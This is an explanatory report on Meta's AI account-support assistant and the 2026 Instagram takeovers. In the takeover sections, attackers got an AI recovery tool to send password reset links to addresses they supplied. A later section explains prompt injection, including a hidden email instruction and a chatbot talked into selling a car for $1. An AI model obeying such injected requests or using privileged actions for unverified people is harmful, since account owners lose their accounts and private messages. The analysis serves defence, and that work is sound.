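The assistant's limits are most frustrating for people who have already lost an account. CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human after* (2026) reports that Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts on September 24, 2026. Five days later, she said that she had been able to talk only to Meta's AI chatbots and that they had not resolved the problem. CP24 does not identify the chatbots, so the support assistant may not have been among them. Even if it was, a chatbot that can explain a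 ban but not lift it could not have restored her accounts.

People in the European Union can also take a dispute with Meta to a certified outside body under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. Notebookcheck explains that the platform pays for the process and the user pays only a small fee. Germany has two such bodies, User Rights and Platform Control. Their decisions do not bind Meta, but users can still go to court. Meta must tell users about the dispute bodies, but it has not said whether the assistant mentions them when someone in the EU asks how to appeal.

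### What Meta has not disclosed about the technology

Neither the March announcement nor the product page identifies the AI model behind the assistant. Meta also does not publish a list of the information the assistant can read and the changes it can make.

The assistant's permissions matter more to users than the name of its model. A chatbot usually takes an action by sending a request to other software, such as a program that changes the audience for a post. The company that runs the chatbot decides which programs it can use and what checks each one makes. For example, a program that changes an email address could require a password regardless of what the chatbot sends. If the company instead relies on the chatbot to judge whether the user seems genuine, someone may be able to get the change made with a convincing message.

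Meta has not said which of these approaches the assistant uses. It also has not said whether users can see a record of the assistant's actions or undo them from the chat. After a theft, such a record would show Dana what the thief had asked the assistant to change.

Meta also has not said whether or when the assistant passes a conversation to an employee. Engadget could not find out during the December test, and the March announcement did not make it clear. Meta promised in that announcement that people would have a role in critical decisions about accounts, but this does not mean that users can talk to them.

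### Whether Meta uses support chats to improve its AI

It is not clear whether Meta uses conversations with the support assistant to improve its AI. According to a help page for Meta AI, the company's general-purpose chatbot, Meta uses people's "interactions with AIs to improve AI at Meta". Depending on the region, Meta can also use interactions with its AI products to personalize content and ads. If Meta AI cannot answer a question, Meta shares the user's messages and some general information, such as their region, with selected partners.

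Some of this language is broad enough to include the support assistant, which is an AI from Meta. But the help page explains how to chat with Meta AI in its own app and on its website, and does not mention account support. Meta might have different rules for support because people may reveal more sensitive information there. For example, Dana might give the assistant her old email address, describe the theft and explain how the thief got in.

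When a business uses Meta's AI to reply to customers, Meta notifies the customers that it may use their messages and feedback to improve its AI, and that both Meta and the business can see the conversation. The support assistant's product page and the March announcement contain no equivalent notice. Meta may show one inside the chat, but it does not explain on its public pages whether it uses support chats the same way. Until Meta clarifies this, Dana would be wise to leave out personal details that the assistant does not need.

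### How to recognize the real assistant

Since only the user can start a chat with the assistant, Dana can dismiss any unexpected message from "Meta Support". But she could still contact a fake that she finds herself. NPR reached the fake Facebook support line in 2017 by calling it, and a fraudulent website with a chat window could work the same way. Dana therefore also needs to open the assistant from the Facebook or Instagram app or from Meta's own Help Center, rather than from a link in a message or an ad.

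This is hardest for people who are locked out, because they cannot use the menus inside the app and may search the web for help. They are also the most likely to be asked for a password, login code or copy of an ID, and to be desperate enough to send it.

Replies that businesses generate with Meta's AI are labeled "generated by AI", but they come from the business's chat, not from Meta's account support. A label on a message is therefore not enough to identify the assistant.

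If Dana gets an email about a report she filed, she can ignore the link and check the app, where the real updates appear. But she shouldn't assume that every email from Meta is fake, because a genuine security alert may contain the link she needs to undo a theft.

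## How the assistant compares with Meta's earlier support

The assistant replies faster than Meta's earlier support did, and it can make some changes that a help article can only describe. Meta has not shown that the assistant solves more problems than the earlier support did. The March release did little for people who could not log in, because login help covered only select cases in the US and Canada.

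The table compares the assistant, as Meta announced it in March 2026, with the four main ways to get help before it.

| | Help Center articles | Report and appeal forms | Recovery page | Meta Verified chat | The assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waiting time** | None | From minutes to no reply at all | Weeks or months in the reported cases | A day in one case, no solution after three months in another | Usually under five seconds for a reply |
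| **Use of account details** | No | Reviewers look at parts of the profile | Yes, such as the owner's usual devices | Probably | Yes, but Meta does not specify which |
| **Power to act** | No | Meta may remove or restore something | Can send a reset link | Has restored an account | Yes, for some requests on Facebook |
| **Help when locked out** | Many steps need a login | Appeals against a ban | Yes | Only through another account | Select cases in the US and Canada |
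| **Access to a human** | No | Perhaps a reviewer, but no conversation | Perhaps a reviewer, but no conversation | Yes, according to Meta | Not promised |

### Waiting time

Meta said in March that the assistant can respond "typically in under five seconds". The same day, it added an update to its December announcement that left out "typically", a stronger promise because it doesn't allow for some slow replies.

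Both versions measure only the time to a reply. If Dana tells the assistant that someone has stolen her account and it asks for her username four seconds later, Meta can count that as a fast response even if she is still locked out a month later.

Meta compared the five seconds with the time it takes to search the Help Center or look for answers on other websites. That comparison is reasonable for someone looking for a notification setting, but the longest waits began after people had found the right form and submitted it. One user who complained to an attorney general had been trying for about two years. A Facebook user told CHOICE, an Australian consumer group, that they appealed a suspension immediately and heard nothing for two weeks. The assistant could have filed that appeal faster, but Meta would still have had to decide it.

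An appeal can score well on speed without being decided well. Jasmine Ault, the Toronto woman who lost three accounts in September 2026, learned within minutes of appealing that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again. SmarterArticles' blog post *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) reports this detail, citing CBC News.

The time from a person's first request to a solution would be more informative, as long as it included people who never got a solution. Meta has not published that figure for the assistant or any of its earlier support options.

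### Use of the person's account details

A Help Center article is the same for everyone, so users have to work out which instructions apply to their phone and version of the app. Meta says the assistant tailors its help to the user's account, device and recent activity. This is probably its clearest advantage over the articles for everyday questions.

The older routes also used some account details, but reviews of reported accounts relied on information such as the name and photos, which a thief can leave unchanged.

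Recent account activity would be much better evidence. In its March announcement, Meta described another AI system, built to enforce its rules, that stopped a takeover because it detected a login from a new location, a changed password and profile edits. Each looked harmless on its own. Dana's account would show a similar pattern, which would be good reason to take her story seriously if the assistant could access it. Meta has not said whether the support assistant can access these records.

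Ault found a record of suspicious login attempts from shortly before Meta disabled her Facebook account, and Meta had linked her phone number to a person in India, according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). She suspects that someone tried to hack her. She may be wrong, but both clues were in Meta's records, and the chatbots she talked to could not resolve the problem.

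The assistant should also limit what it reveals until Dana has proved who she is, because the person typing could be the thief. Telling the thief which email address is on the account, or which devices Meta trusts, would help him with the next step.

### Power to act

Unlike a help article, the assistant can carry out some requests on Facebook. Logged-in users could already do most of these things in the settings or with a form, so the assistant mainly saves them effort.

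The assistant compares less favorably with a human agent. An agent on the Meta Verified chat restored Tova Ridgway's stolen Facebook account within a day. Meta's descriptions of the assistant do not show that it could have done the same.

Human agents did not always use their powers well. Daniel Gomez had nearly two dozen chats and never got his Facebook account back. In July 2025, when many users were complaining about sudden bans, paying subscribers described agents who were dismissive and closed their chats, according to a TechCrunch report cited by SmarterArticles. An assistant that reliably did a few things might help more people than agents who could restore accounts but usually didn't. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether it does, because Meta has not published how often either one succeeds.

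### Help for people who are locked out

After the March release, most people who could not log in still had to use the recovery page. A locked-out user in the US or Canada can find out whether the assistant will handle their case only by trying it.

If the assistant does accept her case, she can explain in her own words that, for example, a thief changed her email address on Tuesday and she still has the laptop she has used for years. A form with fixed choices might have no place for these details. But the thief could write the same thing, so the assistant would still need to check the laptop, her ID or something else that he does not have.

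### The rise of more than 30% in recovered accounts

In December 2025, Meta reported that it had increased the "relative success rate" of hacked-account recovery in the US and Canada by more than 30% that year.

"Relative" most likely means that the rise is a percentage of the old success rate. If 40 of every 100 attempts used to succeed, a 30 percent relative rise would add 12, because 30 percent of 40 is 12. The new figure would be 52, not the 70 a reader might get by adding 30 to 40.

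Meta did not publish the old rate, and a 30% rise could leave the new rate low or high depending on where it started. The starting figures in this table are invented.

| Successful attempts per 100 before | Successful attempts per 100 after a 30% rise | Attempts per 100 that still fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 87 |
| 40 | 52 | 48 |
| 70 | 91 | 9 |

Recovery still almost always fails in the top row, while in the bottom row it works for almost everyone. Nothing in the announcement narrows down the old success rate except the 30% rise, which means it must have been below about 77 in 100, since a 30% rise from there would bring it to 100.

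Meta also did not define an attempt. If Dana opens the recovery page, sees that she has to upload her license and gives up, Meta could count her as a failure or leave her out. If she tries five times and succeeds on the fifth, Meta could count one success in five attempts or treat all five as a single successful attempt. A change in how Meta counted could therefore raise the success rate even if no more people recovered their accounts.

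The success rate may also include accounts that went to the wrong person. If a thief passes the checks and Meta sends him a reset link, the attempt looks successful until somebody notices. Easier checks could therefore raise the success rate partly by letting in more thieves. To rule this out, Meta would have to publish how many recovered accounts went to the wrong person.

#### Whether the assistant caused the rise

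Meta published the figure for this rise on December 4, 2025, the day it announced a small test of the assistant, so the figure does not reflect the wider release in March 2026. The assistant cannot have caused much of the rise unless that test had an enormous effect.

Meta credited the rise to its changes to account recovery, such as the optional selfie video. It said it had used AI in this work, a much broader claim than saying that a chatbot did it.

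Six months later, Meta credited a different kind of tool, its new automated customer service programs called "agents", with increasing recoveries in the US and Canada by 30% in 2025. Isaac and Tan (2026) reported in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* that Meta said this while answering questions about the Instagram takeovers. Both explanations could be true if the agents ran some of the new recovery steps. But Meta did not identify the agents in its statement, so we cannot tell from it whether the support assistant was one of them.

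The measure also changed. In December, Meta referred to a success rate, whereas Isaac and Tan wrote that the number of users who recovered their accounts had risen. The difference matters because Meta also reported in December that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% worldwide over the past year.

The success rate can rise while the number of recovered accounts falls. In an invented example, thieves took 1,000 accounts one year and 400 owners got theirs back. The next year, thieves took only 700, and the success rate rose from 40% to 52%. That makes 364 recoveries, fewer than the year before. For the number of recoveries to rise by 30%, to 520, the success rate would have to reach about 74%.

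This does not prove that either version is wrong. Hacks fell worldwide but may have fallen less in the US and Canada, and some people recover accounts they lost in an earlier year. The reporters may also have paraphrased the December figure loosely, in which case the success rate is the safer version to quote.

### Access to a human

Meta still says that a Meta Verified subscription includes direct help from human agents, according to The Canadian Press. Ault paid for the subscription but told the news agency that she could not contact a human.

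According to CBC News, as relayed by SmarterArticles, Ault paid US$14.99 for the Standard tier because she thought it would get her help from a person. The "enhanced support" turned out to be another AI chatbot, which closed her ticket and told her she had reached her limit of support interactions.

Ridgway had better luck for the same price two years earlier. The two cases are not enough to show that Meta replaced its paid agents with chatbots in between. Gomez's chats in 2024 already seemed to include bots. Ridgway and Ault also had different problems, since a hacker had taken Ridgway's account and Meta had disabled Ault's.

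Meta has cut its staff since releasing the assistant. Its May 2026 layoffs affected about 8,000 employees, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Meta did not tell investors how many of them had judged accounts or handled appeals.

According to SmarterArticles, Meta did not directly answer The Canadian Press's questions about Ault's case and instead pointed to its announcement about account support, which includes the March update on the assistant. This suggests that Meta considers the assistant part of its answer to people like Ault, but in that reply Meta did not explain how they can reach a person if the assistant cannot help.

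Markus Giesler, a marketing professor at York University in Toronto, told The Canadian Press that efforts to regulate social media should cover people's ability to talk to a human at the company. He sees cases like Ault's as a matter of "platform accountability" and not just customer service, because losing an account can damage someone's career and finances.

### What users have reported

The good reports come from Meta, which said in March that among people who had given feedback, "the majority report a positive experience" with the assistant. Meta did not say how many people had given feedback or how large the majority was.

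The claim could be true even if the assistant had disappointed most of its users. Suppose 1,000 people used it, 50 left feedback, and 26 of those responses were positive. Most of the feedback would be positive, but nobody would know what the other 950 people thought. They might have been happier than those who responded, since annoyed customers are often more likely to leave feedback, or they might have given up before they were asked.

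The ratings also depend on when Meta asks for them, which it has not said. If it asks right after the assistant replies, Dana might rate a clear and friendly answer well, then discover an hour later that the instructions do not work. Because Meta made the claim on the day of the general release, the feedback must have come mainly from people in the test.

Press coverage since the release has been mostly negative. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that users with stolen accounts complained they had no way to escalate their problem to a human. This is the most serious gap for Dana because, if the assistant cannot assess her passport and her old laptop, she needs it to pass the case to someone who can.

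Getting a journalist interested still worked better for some people than official support. Meta restored several disabled accounts after The New York Times asked about them in July 2026. The Canadian Press noted that hackers had broken into two of those accounts before Meta disabled them.

Many more people have complained through a petition, *Meta Wrongfully Disabling Accounts with No Human Customer Support*. Its organizers describe users "stranded in automated loops" who pay for Meta Verified and still get no real help. SmarterArticles cites TechCrunch's count of about 25,500 signatures in early July 2025. A year later, Constantin reported more than 60,000 on what appears to be the same petition. The assistant cannot have caused the signatures added before December 2025, and the later ones may concern bans more than support. But the growth suggests that many users still wanted a person after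 Meta gave them a chatbot.

Detailed accounts from satisfied users are hard to find, but this is weak evidence against the assistant, because people rarely publicize routine help such as a change to their privacy settings. The public complaints are mainly about stolen and disabled accounts, which are the most serious problems and the ones the assistant is least able to help with. It may do much better with simple requests.

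### Independent tests and resolution rates

No independent test of the assistant appears to exist. Meta also does not seem to have published the assistant's resolution rate, the share of problems it solves, which the five-second figure does not measure.

Meta's executives did not mention the assistant on the April and July 2026 earnings calls. They gave figures for two other AI products, and those figures are easy to mistake for evidence about the assistant.

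In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li said that common account issues were "being resolved at a 20% higher rate". She was talking about the Meta AI business assistant, which helps advertisers with their campaigns and accounts. She did not give a starting rate, and the 30% figure also lacks one.

In July, Li told investors that an AI agent used by Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, for customer service on WhatsApp had resolved 85% of conversations without human help. The figure came from Movida, and booking a car is much easier to automate than deciding who owns a stolen account.

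These figures suggest that Meta could measure how often the support assistant solves a problem. The gradual release gave Meta a good opportunity to do this by comparing people who already had the assistant with similar people who were still waiting for it. For logged-in users, Meta could count how many had to ask for help again within a week. For locked-out users, it would need to count both the owners who got their accounts back and the strangers who got into other people's accounts.

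## The Instagram account takeovers of April and May 2026

Between April 17 and May 31, 2026, strangers may have used an AI-assisted recovery tool to get into the Instagram accounts of as many as 20,225 people. Meta's system sent password reset links to the strangers at email addresses that did not belong to the accounts. Meta blamed a bug in separate code and said the AI was not at fault. Outside experts blamed Meta for letting a chatbot start password resets without proper controls.

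### How strangers got the reset links

When someone locked out of Instagram asked High Touch Support (HTS) for a reset link, the system should have compared the address they gave with the one on the account and rejected the request if the two didn't match. Meta told Nebraska's attorney general that the system "did not properly verify" the match. It sent the link to the address given in the request.

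A thief would normally have to get into Dana's email to use a reset link. The bug in the recovery system let him skip that step. He also didn't need her password or have to trick her into doing anything.

The attackers got into the accounts as an owner would, by choosing a new password and logging in. Krebs on Security (2026) cited a security blog's report that nobody had breached a back-end database at Meta.

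### What two-factor authentication prevented

A stranger with a reset link could change an account's password, but couldn't log in if the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. In that case, the owner would at worst have to reset the password again.

Hackers who released a video of the method said it failed against accounts with two-factor authentication, which matches Meta's description. Krebs on Security concluded that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form of two-factor authentication Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack.

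Some early coverage gave the impression that the hackers could get past two-factor authentication (2FA). Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that changing the email address allowed them to complete 2FA. Engadget corrected *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) on June 10 to clarify that hackers triggered password resets on accounts with 2FA but did not take them over.

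The confusion may come from reports that the system emailed the attackers a one-time code. A code sent to an address that someone has just supplied proves only that they can read mail there, not that they own the account.

### When the flaw became known

Meta reported that the breach began on April 17 and that it discovered the problem on May 31, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), a message to affected users, covers the same period of just over six weeks, which started about four weeks after the assistant's general release.

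Some people may have known about the flaw before April. Engadget cited a 404 Media report that Telegram users had been discussing it since March. Isaac and Tan wrote that a group of hackers discovered the flaw in May, although a photo caption with their article gives March. If Meta's start date is right, someone had discovered it before May.

The March date could be right if people discussed the flaw for weeks before using it, or if Meta's investigation missed the earliest cases. The March messages may also have been about a different weakness. Krebs on Security reported that word spread across several Telegram channels on May 31, which is consistent with a few people having kept the method to themselves until then.

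This uncertainty explains why reports differ on how long the attacks lasted. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* describes "months-long" abuse, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's dates unless the count starts in March. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20000 accounts* gives "nearly seven weeks" and calls the vulnerability "already-known". The press had reported the flaw several days earlier, so the phrase probably doesn't mean Meta had known about it all along. Nothing published so far establishes that anyone at Meta knew before May 31.

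### When Meta closed it

Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, wrote on June 1 that the company had resolved the issue. Security Affairs' *Meta AI Recovery Tool Flaw Exposed 20,000+ Instagram Accounts* (2026) instead says Meta pulled the tool in "early June".

On June 2, more Instagram users said they had lost their accounts. TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026) also reported that members of a Telegram channel were advertising stolen usernames and claiming that the method still worked. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* repeated the claim that takeovers had continued.

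The evidence that takeovers continued after May 31 is weak. TechCrunch cautioned that it was hard to know whether the same technique was behind all the cases. Someone who sells stolen usernames has a reason to claim that his method still works, and some owners may not have noticed until Tuesday that they had lost an account over the weekend. Meta had also begun sending password reset emails to secure accounts, which some people could have mistaken for a new attack. But Meta has published nothing that would let outsiders rule out later takeovers.

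### Whose accounts the attackers wanted

Many of the attackers wanted valuable usernames. Collectors pay for "OG handles", short or common names that Instagram's earliest users claimed, such as a first name or the name of a country. According to TechCrunch, thieves used to get them by tricking the owner, taking over a phone number or bribing someone at a telecom company. The Telegram account that posted the video boasted of usernames worth a total of more than half a million dollars at resale. If Dana's username is "dana", a thief might want her account just for the username.

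Other attackers posted propaganda. They used the account of John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force, to compare the war in Iran to American involvement in Vietnam. Isaac and Tan found in internal Meta documents that his account and that of SimpliSafe, a home security company, were among those affected.

The evidence is less clear for the most famous victim, the Obama White House account, which had been inactive since 2017. Posts appeared on it that insulted President Trump and claimed the White House was under Shiite control. Engadget reported that Meta confirmed the hack to TMZ but didn't explain how it happened. According to TechCrunch, Meta disputed that the account was part of this campaign, but Isaac and Tan attributed the takeover to the bug. CPO Magazine reported that Stone also denied that the attackers had targeted world leaders' accounts, but his denial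 may not cover an archived account from a former president's time in office.

The public evidence linking the takeover of the cosmetics retailer Sephora's account to the hackers' claims is mainly timing. 404 Media, which broke the story on June 1, wrote that the claims "coincide" with the takeover of that account and several others.

Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, found that her password had changed without her knowledge and that Instagram kept logging her out. She told Reuters that reinstating her account took about five to ten minutes (*Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, 2026). A well-known researcher may get help faster than most people.

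### What the attackers could see

An attacker who logged in to Dana's account could see her email address, phone number, date of birth, direct messages, posts, stories and account activity. Meta told Nebraska that it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had viewed.

The direct messages also expose people whose own accounts were secure. If a friend had sent Dana a home address or a private photo, the attacker could see it even if the friend used 2FA.

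Attackers may also have reached Facebook and Threads accounts connected to the Instagram account. Meta told users that it had emailed people whose Facebook accounts were affected and sent notifications in the Threads app to people whose Threads accounts were affected. Anyone who received neither could assume their connected accounts were safe.

### Reconciling the counts

Four figures have circulated, and they measure different things.

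| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 34,000 accounts | Internal Meta documents seen by The New York Times | Accounts affected in some way |
| 20,225 people | Meta's report to Maine | People whose accounts a stranger probably entered |
| About 20,000 accounts | The same internal documents | Breached accounts |
| More than 3,500 accounts | The same internal documents | Accounts whose usernames the attackers changed |

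The second and third figures are close enough that they probably describe the same group. In its count for the states, Meta included only users whose password had been reset through the tool, who did not have 2FA, and whose account an unauthorized person had probably logged in to.

Meta called the 20,225 figure an upper bound because some of these people may have used the tool to get back into their own accounts. SecurityWeek explained this correctly and noted that the real number could be smaller. This Week in Security and The Decoder both misreported the figure as "at least" 20,225.

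That leaves about 14,000 accounts that the documents list as affected but not breached. Many of them may have had 2FA, so an attacker could reset the password but not log in. This fits Engadget's correction, but neither Meta nor Isaac and Tan gave a breakdown of these accounts. Android Authority's headline, *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), overstates the breach, since the documents describe only about 20,000 accounts as breached.

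The accounts with changed usernames must be among the breached ones, because an attacker has to get into an account to rename it. They make up a little over one in six of the 20,000 accounts.

Meta did not specify whether the 20,225 people were all in the United States, but the state figures suggest that they were not. Meta counted 30 people in Maine and 37 in Nebraska. The two states have about 1% of the US population, so if all the victims were American and evenly spread, about 200 would have been there, not 67. Attackers looking for rare usernames would not have chosen victims evenly, which could also explain the low count, but a worldwide total is the simpler explanation.

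### Three names for the tool

Most press reports said the hackers used the support assistant. Gizmodo's *Meta says thousands of Instagram accounts were breached*, for example, described Meta's "AI-powered support chatbot". In its letters to the states, Meta calls the tool High Touch Support (HTS). Its message to users refers only to "our account recovery system" and doesn't mention AI or HTS.

A third name, "IG Forgot Password Chat," appears in the internal documents. Isaac and Tan reported that after the attacks, Meta decided to pause this "ongoing experiment" and leave its other products on.

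There is good evidence that the people who used HTS saw the support assistant, or something with the same name. Screenshots shared by hackers and reproduced by This Week in Security show a chat with the "Meta AI support assistant". The letter on Maine's website also has the file name "Meta_AI_Support_Tool_Incident".

But HTS cannot be the whole assistant. Meta describes HTS as a tool for people locked out of Instagram, while the assistant also answers questions and changes settings for people logged in to Facebook. Meta told the states that it had disabled HTS, but the internal documents show that it kept its other support products running.

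The names most likely refer to parts of one service. The assistant would be the chat that users see, HTS would be the recovery system behind it, and IG Forgot Password Chat would be the experiment that let locked-out users reach the chat from Instagram's login screen. Meta's wording gives this some support. The internal documents say that "all other entrypoints" would stay available, and in its letter to Nebraska, Meta promised to fix a check in the "Instagram recovery entry point".

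Meta has not confirmed that HTS was the support assistant itself, and it may have been a separate product that borrowed the assistant's name and design. The Decoder treats the two as the same, but Meta's notices do not establish that. It is safer to say that attackers exploited HTS, an AI-assisted recovery tool that appeared to users as Meta's support assistant.

### The dispute over the cause

In its letters to the states, Meta said the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a "separate code path", meaning another part of the software. Stone later told The New York Times that some of the company's "internal back-end checks failed" but that the AI agent had not caused this.

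Brian Westnedge, a vice president at the cybersecurity company Red Sift, called the incident "a foundational architecture failure". He told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". A privileged action is one that only certain people should be able to trigger, such as resetting an account's password, which only the account's owner should be able to do.

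Both explanations place the failure in the controls around the model and do not depend on the model having made a strange decision. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance similarly told Reuters that the concern was less AI itself than the safeguards on what it is allowed to do.

Meta's wording implies that the necessary check existed but had a bug, while Westnedge's implies that there was none. Reuters published his comments on June 3, two days before Meta's letter to Nebraska, so he did not have Meta's explanation. A video of a takeover would not show whether the check was broken or missing.

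The claim that the tool worked properly also depends on what counts as the tool. The chatbot's job may have been only to collect an email address and pass it on, which it did, but the account recovery service as a whole failed badly. Android Authority took a middle position, writing that the chatbot had operated within a recovery process that lacked sufficient safeguards.

#### Would an ordinary form have failed too?

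An ordinary web form that passed a new address to the same faulty code would also have let anyone take over accounts, which supports Meta's claim that the AI was not the cause.

But an ordinary "forgot password" form usually has no space for a new address; it asks for a username and sends the link to the address on file. In a chat, people can type anything, including requests that the older software's designers never expected. Adding a chatbot can therefore expose a weakness that was previously harmless. Meta has not said whether this happened here, or whether its engineers wrote the faulty code specifically for the chat.

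Automation also made the mistake easy to repeat. Meta's upper figure averages about 450 people a day over the 45 days, although the attacks may have been concentrated in the final weekend. A human agent might have become suspicious after a few dozen similar requests, but software would flag the pattern only if someone had programmed it to.

Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms* quotes Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, on possible causes within the company. He thought Instagram's engineers were overusing AI and had no incentive to work on security, and he pointed to staff who had reportedly moved from trust and safety work to AI projects. This is plausible, but nothing he cited connects those moves to this bug. Meta has not explained how the bug got through testing or why the company took six weeks to notice it.

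#### Whether it was prompt injection

Reuters reported that experts linked the breach to "prompt injection", a class of attack in which someone writes text that gets a language model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of its developer's. This can work because the model receives the developer's instructions and everyone else's text together and cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow.

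For example, suppose Dana uses an AI program to summarize her email. A stranger sends her a message with a hidden line telling the program to forward her private messages to him. If the program forwards them, the stranger has injected an instruction into it. In an example from Reuters, a customer tricked a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into selling him an SUV for $1.

The Instagram takeovers were prompt injection under this definition if Meta had told the chatbot to refuse new email addresses and the attackers got around that rule. If Meta had instead told it to accept an address and leave the checking to other software, the attackers used the chatbot as Meta had designed it to be used.

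Meta has not published the instructions, but the second explanation fits the evidence better. In the published examples, people make a plain request and don't try to override anything. Willison (2026), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection. He blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a system that could hand over an account after a single request.

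Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, compared the attack to the way criminals talk human support staff into giving them access to an account. He told Krebs on Security that chatbots are just as eager to help and as easy to trick. Engin Kirda, a computer engineering professor at Northeastern University, told Reuters that scammers who used to target people were now targeting AI agents.

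The label matters if Meta chooses the wrong fix because of it. A working check of email addresses would have stopped the takeovers whether or not the attackers had manipulated the model, and training the model to resist manipulation would not have fixed a bug in that check.

### Why the check belongs outside the model

A language model is useful for working out what Dana wants, but it should not decide whether she is entitled to it. A thief can type the same words she does, and the model has little other evidence to tell them apart.

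A safer recovery process divides the work between the model and ordinary software:

1. Dana explains that she is locked out. The model turns her message into a short request containing the action, the account and the email address.
2. A separate program looks up the addresses on the account. It does not read the conversation, so a convincing story makes no difference.
3. If the address matches, the program sends the reset link.
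4. If it does not match, the program refuses or asks for other proof of ownership, such as a selfie video. The software that checks the video records the result, and the model has no way to change it.
5. The model tells Dana what happened and what she can do next.

A support chatbot may have permission to start a reset on any Instagram account, even though the person typing has not yet proved a right to any of them. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone without authority gets it to use its own authority for them. The remedy is to limit the chatbot, in each conversation, to what that person has proved they are allowed to do.

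Instructions to the model are a poor substitute for these limits, because a model may respond differently when the same request is reworded. If a model refuses 999 out of every 1,000 improper requests, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A program that compares two email addresses gives the same answer every time. It also protects against a human agent who believes a thief's story, as long as the agent cannot override it.

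A check outside the model helps only if it works, and Meta says the one on Instagram did not. But a simple check is much easier to test than a conversation. An engineer can submit an address that is not on the account, confirm that the program refuses it, and repeat the test automatically whenever the code changes.

The location of the check also matters, because a new chatbot or form cannot bypass the check if the program that sends the reset links always checks the address itself. Meta's reference to a "separate code path" suggests that requests from HTS may have reached the reset system by a route without a working check.

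Requiring the addresses to match exactly would still not help Dana recover her stolen Facebook account, because the address on file is now the thief's. She needs a check that can weigh other evidence against the address.

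## What Meta changed and what it kept running after the takeovers

On May 31, 2026, Meta disabled High Touch Support (HTS), the Instagram recovery tool that the attackers had used. It promised to fix the email check before bringing the tool back, and it kept its other AI support products running. By early December there was no public sign that HTS had returned. A September copy of Meta's product page still listed the assistant's promised actions on Instagram as "coming soon".

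### Closing the way in

Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in a letter that, on the day it discovered the attacks, it turned HTS off, which removed the faulty code from the live service, and cancelled every reset link the code had produced.

Meta needed the second step because links the tool had already emailed would still work after it was turned off. Suppose a stranger requested a link for Dana's Instagram account on Sunday morning and planned to use it that evening. If Meta cancelled the link before then, it would be useless to him. But if he had requested and used a link on Saturday, he would already have a working password, and Meta would have to remove his access some other way.

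### Getting strangers out of the accounts

Meta put all potentially affected accounts behind a mandatory security checkpoint that required users to verify their identity. It also told the owners to reset their passwords and log in again. Meta's Andy Stone told TechCrunch that the company had secured the affected accounts on Monday, June 1, The Next Web reported. That was a day after Meta shut off the tool, so intruders already in an account may have kept access for some hours longer.

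The checkpoint's effectiveness depended on the proof it required, which Meta described only as "secure, verified channels". Stone added that some people might get security questions when they logged in, according to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*. If a stranger had changed the email address on Dana's account, sending a code to her earlier address or checking for her usual phone would have been safer than sending a code to the new address.

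An owner who regains an account, with its photos and messages, may still lose the username. The attackers changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts. Once a name such as "dana" is free, a thief can claim it for another account and sell it. Meta did not mention usernames in its letter, and it does not appear to have said how many it returned.

### Telling users and regulators

In the first days of June, Instagram sent some users messages warning that it had "detected some suspicious activity" and telling them how to reset their passwords. Stone declined to say at the time how many accounts the attackers had taken.

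On Friday, June 5, Meta told the states how many people were affected. Besides Maine and Nebraska, it notified California and Vermont, according to ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026). ClaimDepot also says all 20,225 people were in the United States, but that is unlikely given the low counts in Maine and Nebraska.

The Maine Attorney General lists June 19 as the date Meta notified the affected people electronically, 19 days after it discovered the attacks. Many of them had probably seen an earlier alert, but someone whose email address the attacker had replaced could easily have missed it.

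Meta did not offer the victims identity theft protection. The information it listed as exposed did not include Social Security numbers or bank details, so the protection might have been of little use to most of them. Victims who had sent a photo of a passport in a direct message had more reason to want it.

### Claims that the takeovers continued

On June 3, two days after Stone said the issue was resolved, Android Authority reported that members of a Telegram channel claimed Meta had only removed the "Get Support" button from Instagram and had left the system behind it running.

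This is technically possible because a button in an app works by sending a request to the company's servers. If Meta had removed only the button, a hacker could still have sent the same request with a script. The channel's members said people were already doing this with scripts and Telegram bots.

Two people more credible than anonymous sellers also reported problems. Jane Manchun Wong, the security researcher whose password had changed without her knowledge, said it had happened again and that someone had hacked her second account, which had a four-letter username. Esther Crawford, a director of product management at Meta, said she had lost a five-letter username. Android Authority did not establish how or when she lost it.

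Wong's second account is the hardest case to reconcile with Meta's explanation, because she said it had 2FA, which the known flaw could not bypass. If someone did get into that account, they probably used another method. If they only reset the password, the known flaw could explain it, but that would suggest the flaw still worked, unless the reset happened before Meta fixed it.

Stone answered that Meta had "already secured impacted accounts" and that some people would receive password reset notifications, but did not say whether the method still worked. Android Authority asked Meta about this and had not received an answer when it published.

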